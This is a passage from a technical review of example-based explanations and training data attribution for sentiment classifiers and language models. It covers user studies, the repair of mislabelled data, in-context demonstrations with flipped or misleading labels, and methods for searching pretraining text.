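For a wrong prediction, AIDE shows all four groups of examples, which may be too much for less experienced users. Between 63% and 66% of participants found the "oppose by contrast" group useful, compared with at least 80% for the "support" group.

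Nematov and colleagues say they didn't include a second explanation method because participants might have guessed which one the researchers preferred and answered accordingly. But people who rate a single method can also guess what the researchers hope to hear, and the study has no ratings of another method to compare theirs with. Researchers usually address this problem by giving each participant one of the methods without saying whether it is the new one.

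A study of this kind can show that people find the display understandable and value some parts of it more than others, but it can't show whether they would have agreed less if the four groups had contained randomly chosen examples, or whether they could predict the classifier's next output.

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of examples with 1,150 users of an online game in which a program tries to recognise sketches. When the program failed to recognise a sketch, some users saw training sketches of the thing they had meant to draw, and others saw sketches from similar classes. Those who saw examples of the intended class felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Examples from similar classes didn't always improve people's opinion of the program, possibly because those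 examples exposed its limitations.

When the classifier makes an error, a user who needs to judge it accurately may be better off with a lower opinion of it. Suppose the user learns that it wrongly labeled "This could have been a brilliant film" as positive. Typical negative reviews would show the kind of complaint the classifier recognizes. Positive reviews containing "brilliant" would make the classifier look worse, but they would be more useful for finding the fault because they would show what it confused the sentence with.

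Lampridis and colleagues tested their synthetic sentences on a nearest-neighbour program instead of people. The program did well even with one or two sentences for each label, but it compared texts only by the words they contained. A person might be put off by bad grammar or notice a difference in meaning that the program ignores. The researchers say a human evaluation is needed.

### Trusting a wrong prediction

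An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong prediction. Reliance on a classifier is appropriate when users accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) describe the evidence on how different styles of explanation affect reliance as mixed. They compared feature-based, example-based and combined explanations in an experiment with 274 people.

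Training examples could plausibly cause over-reliance. In a large set of reviews, a program can nearly always find some that have the predicted label and share a word with the input. If the classifier wrongly labels "This could have been a brilliant film" as positive, the training review "A brilliant, big-hearted comedy" makes that label look well founded. This is another reason to also show at least one opposing example.

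The way examples are displayed may matter too. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) varied whether examples appeared as pictures or as charts of their features, and whether they were arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph. There are fewer ways to display review sentences, but designers still have to decide whether to show opposing examples beside the supporting ones or on a separate screen.

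A test of reliance should report results for correct and wrong predictions separately. If an explanation makes people accept more predictions of both kinds, their overall accuracy can rise only because the classifier is usually right. Hase and Bansal's balanced inputs would suit such a test, but their participants were asked to predict the model's output, not to judge whether it was right.

### What developers ask for

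People who build a classifier have different needs from those who use it. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people, six who developed models and four who used them. None had heard of training data attribution. Users generally had little interest in the training data or no time to examine it. Developers said that most of their work involved data and that faults in the data were a common cause of errors.

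In the follow-up survey, 31 developers imagined investigating two errors, one by a bird-photo classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. They chose how many training examples to see, from 1 to 10. They also chose whether the scores should show the effect of removing the examples, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight, and whether to measure this effect by the loss or a probability.

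| Choice | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Ten examples | 64% |
| One or two examples | 0% |
| More weight | 39% |
| Removal | 38% |
| Changed labels | 23% |

Most training data attribution methods estimate how removing one example would change the loss, but no participant chose that combination. Participants preferred ten examples, which was the maximum, so some may have wanted more. This preference was statistically significant, but the differences between the three actions were not.

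Developers usually had a theory about the error and wanted information to test it, and their comments suggest that this theory influenced which action they chose. Someone who suspected wrong labels wanted to change or remove examples, while someone who thought the training data lacked variety wanted to collect or create more. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that methods should also identify what is missing from the data.

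The survey tested this last wish only indirectly, by giving existing examples extra weight instead of adding new data. These can have quite different effects. Giving "It should have been a great thriller" ten times the weight might teach a sentiment classifier something about "should have been", but it adds no examples of "might have been" or "if only".

Some participants wanted to examine several similar errors together, and some worried that changing the data would affect the rest of the model's behaviour. Others tried every setting and submitted the one that improved performance most, so they may have been choosing a repair instead of an explanation. Neither case involved text, but these concerns seem to apply equally to reviews.

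### Finding and correcting wrong labels

Once someone finds a wrong training label, the obvious fix is to correct it. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in four datasets, including SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. They then ranked the training examples from most to least harmful to overall test accuracy and checked how early the flipped ones appeared. Their Shapley-based method, FreeShap, found the flipped examples sooner than the influence function, TracIn and representer points in seven of eight experiments, and did about as well in the other.

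Their explanation is that a wrong label does more damage in the small subsets that the Shapley value takes into account.

Randomly flipped labels are probably easier to find than real mistakes. A clearly positive review labelled negative stands out, but a wrong label on a sarcastic or neutral sentence may be harder to notice, and a person may be unsure which label is right. The experiment didn't require anyone to make this judgement, because the researchers already knew which labels they had flipped. Sorting the reviews by their loss would be a simpler way to look for errors, and a useful comparison for any attribution method.

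A developer who finds a wrong label can delete the review or correct the label. In the five-review example, review E consists of the word "dull" but has a positive label. The table gives the classifier's scores after each repair.

| Repair | Score of "funny" | Score of "dull" | Score of "funny, dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Delete E | 0.455 | −0.818 | −0.364 |
| Relabel E as negative | 0.467 | −0.867 | −0.400 |

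Both repairs remove evidence that "dull" is positive, but relabelling has a slightly larger effect because it also adds evidence that the word is negative. Both also move "funny, dull" from the boundary to the negative side, so a developer trying to fix only "dull" would change that prediction too.

Deleting harmful training examples in bulk does not always improve accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest FreeShap scores, accuracy improved on three of the four datasets, including Rotten Tomatoes, but not on SST-2.

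### Correcting one prediction with a few training steps

A developer may be able to correct a single error without fully retraining the classifier. Schioppa and colleagues corrected BERT's errors on SST-2 by briefly training it on relabelled supporting examples. Training it on the 50 strongest opposing examples, with their labels unchanged, also corrected errors far more often than training it on relabelled random examples.

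Most SST-2 labels are already correct, so the relabelling method deliberately makes them wrong. To correct the prediction for "This could have been a brilliant film", a program might train the classifier to treat "A brilliant, big-hearted comedy" as negative. This may well change the prediction, but it doesn't correct a fault in the training data. Using opposing examples avoids the problem because it trains the classifier further on real negative reviews, such as "It should have been a great thriller". That version failed for an image classifier with ten classes, where only 54% of the opposing examples had the desired label.

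Schioppa and colleagues also tested the more natural case, in which the supporting example really is mislabelled. They used Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, a dataset known to contain many labelling errors. The model wrongly labelled one comment toxic, apparently because the commenter had written "Stupid me" while apologising. The top supporting example was another apology, "By the way, sorry about that stupid edit", which had been labelled toxic, wrongly in the researchers' view.

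They collected 14 such pairs and trained the model on the corrected example from each. For comparison, they shuffled the pairs, so that each wrong prediction got a corrected example from another pair with the same kind of error.

| Corrected example | Average steps to change the prediction | Other predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| From the same pair | 3.0 | 98.1% |
| From another pair | 5.1 | 96.3% |

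The matched examples worked faster and disturbed other predictions slightly less. But the researchers picked the pairs by hand, and they note that some comments lacked the context needed to be sure of the right label. Finding such examples also takes time. In their main experiments, approximating the Hessian took up to two hours, and scoring the training data then took a few minutes.

In the main experiments, the last measure used a fixed set of 50 test examples. Schioppa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish texts similar to the corrected one from unrelated texts, and that they didn't check whether a correction carries over to similar texts. A corrected sentiment classifier might get "This could have been a brilliant film" right but still label "It might have been a wonderful comedy" positive. It might also start labelling "This is a brilliant film" negative. Before keeping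 the correction, a developer should test the classifier on new sentences with the same kind of implied criticism and on new sentences of plain praise.

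## What do fine-tuning examples leave out when the classifier began as a language model?

The four-review classifier starts with both weights at zero, so its responses to "funny" and "dull" come entirely from its four reviews. A classifier built on BERT starts with parameters already trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain plenty of praise and complaint. Much of its response to "brilliant" may therefore come from pretraining sentences, which have no sentiment labels and can't appear in a list of fine-tuning examples.

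### Classifying without labelled reviews

BERT's pretraining task, filling in missing words, is enough to make it a rough sentiment classifier. A program adds "This is" and a blank to the end of a review, and BERT gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The program compares only the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". If "great" has a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.02, the program labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

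Wang and colleagues, who developed FreeShap, fine-tuned their classifiers from this prompt. Fine-tuning then adjusts an existing preference between two words instead of training a new final layer from random numbers, and it needs few labelled reviews. In their selection test, fine-tuning on a random 2% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, at most 213, raised accuracy by 19.7 percentage points over the prompt alone. Random samples of 4%, 6% and 8% gave gains of 19.5, 20.7 and 20.2 points, so the extra sentences added almost nothing. The prompt alone was probably well above chance, because a gain of 20 points from 50% would have left BERT at about 70%, while Han and colleagues' version reached 89.6% on much the same sentences in SST-2.

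Larger models need even fewer examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to classify reviews without showing it any examples. It got 90.4% right on SST-2 and 92.4% on IMDb, though the IMDb figure excludes the 12.2% of outputs that matched neither label. These results are about as good as BERT's after fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences. But Llama's developers had trained it to follow instructions, and that training may have included labelled reviews.

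Labelled examples may matter most for showing where the boundaries between a dataset's labels lie. In *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025), models given no examples separated positive from negative financial texts well but usually misclassified neutral ones. Adding a few examples to the prompt improved the results for neutral texts without making the others worse.

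### The four reviews with a head start

Suppose pretraining has already given "funny" a weight of 0.5 and "dull" a weight of −0.5, and the penalty now pulls the weights towards these values instead of zero. This is a simple stand-in for fine-tuning, which often leaves the parameters close to where they started. The equations for the best weights become

4 · w(funny) + w(dull) = 1.5

w(funny) + 3 · w(dull) = −2.5

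The solution is w(funny) = 0.636 and w(dull) = −1.045. The table compares the score of the test review "funny" with and without the head start.

| Reviews used in training | Score, starting from zero | Score, with pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.455 | 0.636 |
| All except A | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| C and D only | −0.200 | 0.200 |

With pretraining, the four reviews together raise the score by only 0.136, and their Shapley values would add up to this amount instead of the whole score. Review A still looks influential, because removing it lowers the score by 0.136. But removing both A and B no longer makes the label negative, and neither does removing any other set of reviews, so a search for the smallest set that flips the label would correctly find none.

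C also changes from a supporting example to a very weak opposing one. The weight of "dull" is now slightly below C's label of −1, so C raises it instead of lowering it, which leaves "funny" to account for more of D's negative label. Even the sign of a review's effect can therefore depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Where an explanation could look

A language model's prediction can depend on pretraining documents, fine-tuning reviews, and examples that the user puts in the prompt.

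| Examples | What a program can calculate | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | Text matches and approximate gradient scores; removal effects by retraining only for small models | Anyone with the documents, plus the parameters for gradient scores |
| Fine-tuning reviews | Influence, similarity and Shapley scores; removal effects for small groups of predictions | Anyone with the labelled reviews and the parameters |
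| Examples in the prompt | The effect of removing each example, without retraining | Anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model |

Outsiders can search the pretraining documents only if the developer publishes them. The developers of OLMo, an open language model, published its training corpus, Dolma. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that searches Dolma for the nearest neighbours of a text. As with any neighbour search, a match doesn't show that the matching document affected the output.

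### Fine-tuning examples in larger models

Wang and colleagues also tested their method on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, which they fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. For the sentence "a magnificent drama well worth tracking down", FreeShap's top supporting example was "a consummate actor incapable of being boring", and TracIn's was "superb". The influence function's was "most of it given to children", which was labeled positive but which the model classified as negative.

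When Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained Llama 2, accuracy fell faster using FreeShap's scores than using those of the other methods. The difference was clearest on an inference task and less clear on film reviews, possibly because Llama 2 needed few labelled reviews to classify sentiment, so removing some had little effect. The influence function may also have been at a disadvantage because the more accurate version used for BERT required too much computation for Llama 2.

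Schoenegger and Roth's comparison used newer models, but for text generation.

Fine-tuning examples should matter more when their labels conflict with what the model already does. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this kind of conflict by swapping "yes" and "no" in a task where the model judges whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Examples in the prompt alone gave poor results, while fine-tuning did much better. Similarly, if a company labels polite complaints "positive", pretraining is unlikely to supply that rule, so the labelled reviews are the obvious place to look for it.

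### Examples in the prompt

A user can put a few labelled reviews, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the review to classify. The demonstrations affect the output without changing any parameters, a process called in-context learning.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that removing part of a prompt and running the model again measures that part's influence directly, but each removal requires another run. Removing each of eight demonstrations in turn therefore takes nine runs, including one with the full prompt. Testing every subset of the eight would take 256 runs and allow exact Shapley values to be calculated. For prompts with many passages, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs it takes to approximate all the leave-one-out values at once.

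These effects are exact only for a particular prompt. Removing a demonstration also changes the positions of those around it, and position can matter a great deal.

### Why a demonstration can help with the wrong label

A demonstration's label can matter little. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 demonstrations each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, and by 2.6 points on average for classification.

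Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Demonstrations that didn't pair texts with labels were about as useful as none, or worse.

A demonstration could be useful even if it labels "A brilliant, big-hearted comedy" as "negative". It still shows that the inputs are film reviews, that "negative" is a possible answer, and that a label follows each review. The model can get the connection between "brilliant" and praise from pretraining.

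A removal test measures all these effects together. To separate them, a developer could change only the demonstration's label, then replace only its text. If only the second change affects the prediction, the demonstration probably matters for its topic or wording.

Some individual results differ greatly from Min and colleagues' averages. On a set of financial news sentences labelled by sentiment, random labels lowered the score of one model, GPT-J, by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a mild test, because about half of them are still correct when there are only two possible labels. Flipping every label instead gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts its earlier training.

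*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested the effect of flipped labels on six tasks, including SST-2, with 16 demonstrations per label. Small models mostly kept their original answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it largely followed the flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that flipped labels influenced larger models more. But training models to follow instructions made them less likely to reverse their answers.

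Krishna Kumar's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fall in between. Eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised accuracy slightly, to 92.5% on SST-2 and 93.7% on IMDb. Eight with flipped labels lowered it to 47.4% and 48.4%, so the model followed the flipped labels about half the time. The reported "semantic override rate" of exactly zero is not evidence about the model, because the measure counts predictions that match both the correct label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

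With more demonstrations, a model may adopt flipped labels completely. On financial sentiment, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

### When correct labels cause errors

A set of demonstrations can also mislead a model even if every label is correct. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight demonstrations with the same label and tested them on texts of the opposite class. For sentiment, accuracy was 84 to 100 points lower than with balanced labels. The models seemed to treat the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers. They had at most 8 billion parameters and no instruction training, and the sentiment test had only ten texts per class.

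In a similar task with "dog" and "cat" as labels, one model still got 42% right when seven of the eight demonstrations had the label that was incorrect for the test items. When all eight had that label, accuracy fell to zero. A removal test on a prompt like this could attribute nearly all of the accuracy to the one demonstration with the other label. A user might then look for the reason in that demonstration's wording, when it mattered only because it showed that there was a second possible answer.

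In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 32 SST-2 demonstrations, reversed the sentiment of some, and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for a film. With all 32 changed, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the reviews with neutral factual sentences did little harm, so the drop was not simply a failure to identify the task. The researchers suggest that the model learned the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary reviews.

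The effect was much weaker when changed and unchanged demonstrations were mixed. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 96.9% when a random half of its demonstrations was changed. Position mattered for Llama-2-7B, which reached 72.9% with 28 changed demonstrations in random positions but only 58.1% when they were the last 28 before the test review. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models were almost unaffected even with all 32 changed.

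A developer might use similar demonstrations to correct the error on "This could have been a brilliant film". Qiu and colleagues' results suggest mixing "could have been" sentences with plain praise, particularly for a small model, so the model doesn't start treating all praise as complaint.

Newer models can still follow misleading demonstrations. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models demonstrations of false rules about science, mathematics, history and computing, with cues that the rule was, for example, only a personal theory. Among answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, the share that matched the facts ranged from 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.08% for GPT-5.6 Sol, across six commercial and open models. In separate tests on Qwen3 models, removing the demonstrations helped much more than removing the statement of the rule. Sentiment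 may be different because its labels depend more on judgement, but these results make it risky to assume that capable models ignore bad demonstrations.

### Searching the pretraining text

The pretraining corpus is the hardest of the three places to search because it is so large and retraining the model takes so much compute. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on smaller problems where they know which documents the model learned from.

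In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function. They measured each attribution method's recall, the share of the documents about a fact that it ranked at the top. With one document per fact, recall was about 0.9 for TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, and 0.70 for EK-FAC. With 50 documents per fact, it fell below 0.1 for TRAK and to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Even with one document per fact, TRAK's recall dropped close to zero when they added documents that looked like the test question but concerned other functions.

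BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout. The task was easy for it because each fact contained distinctive names or words.

Sentiment would probably be harder for both kinds of method. The evidence that "brilliant" expresses praise must be spread over far more than 50 documents, and a film review usually contains no unique name that could be used to find them.

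Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the usual loss is −log p. They replaced it with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient is related to the usual one by

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of new loss

When the model predicts a token with 99% probability, the usual gradient is 100 times smaller. So once the model has learned the few words that state a fact, those words can contribute almost nothing to a document's score. Averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further.

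In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 0.30, the new loss raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. The new loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times in retraining tests on an existing set of facts. It might help with sentiment too, since a long document may contain only one relevant phrase, but these experiments don't test that.

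### Text search or gradients?

Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results on whether text search or influence functions find the right documents more often. Yu and colleagues say the benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why.

A matching document may also share a topic with the output without having supplied its content. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested this with invented encyclopedia articles and near-copies that lacked the facts needed for the answer. The best text search put a correct source in its top ten results for 37.3% of answers. A ranking model trained to tell real sources from the near-copies did so for 52.2%. These scores measure whether a document supports an answer, not whether removing it would change the answer.

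Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested more directly how training passages affect the model. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. To evaluate a ranking, they trained the original model for one step on the top passages and measured the percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

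| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 3 | Literary texts, top passage | Literary texts, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 4.3 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 90.8 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 3.9 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| GECKO (representations) | 43.5 | 55.6 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 101.2 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25 was best at finding a single Wikipedia passage, probably because the generated sentences shared names with their sources. It did much worse on literary texts, where the researchers were looking for influences on style. Sentiment seems closer to style than to facts, since many passages can contribute to it without sharing distinctive words. But DABGO's ranking ignores the direction of a change, so it can't separate supporting from opposing passages.

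The researchers also tested the rankings by deleting each method's top 20, 50 or 100 literary passages and retraining a GPT-2-style model from scratch each time. The loss on the generated text was higher after removing DABGO's choices than after removing those of BM25, TrackStar or GECKO. This is the right kind of test for a causal claim, but it covered only four generated texts and a corpus of 2 million tokens, which is tiny for a language model.

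### From a list of documents to an explanation

Even an accurate list of pretraining documents may not help much in deciding what to train on next, because the model has already learned from those documents and training on more like them might add little. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write that attribution's "distinctive utility is explanation", and argue that it should instead help developers find out which properties of the documents matter. A ranking applies to one training run, but developers can test a property on new data and other models.

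Their paper reports no new experiments, but it discusses one by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, which is closer to sentiment than invented facts are. Removing the 10% of training documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When the researchers identified the toxic passages more precisely and penalised them during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

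Matlin and colleagues caution that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation behind it, and that a pattern people can understand may not be the one the model depends on. They also say their position would fail if using properties found through attribution to select training data worked no better than less compute-intensive methods given the same total computation.

If the classifier mislabels "This could have been a brilliant film", a developer might notice that "could have been" seldom appears near "brilliant" in the influential pretraining documents and hypothesize that this contributed to the error. The developer could test the hypothesis without repeating pretraining, by fine-tuning one copy of the model on new "could have been" sentences and another on the same number of ordinary complaints, then comparing them on sentences neither copy has seen.
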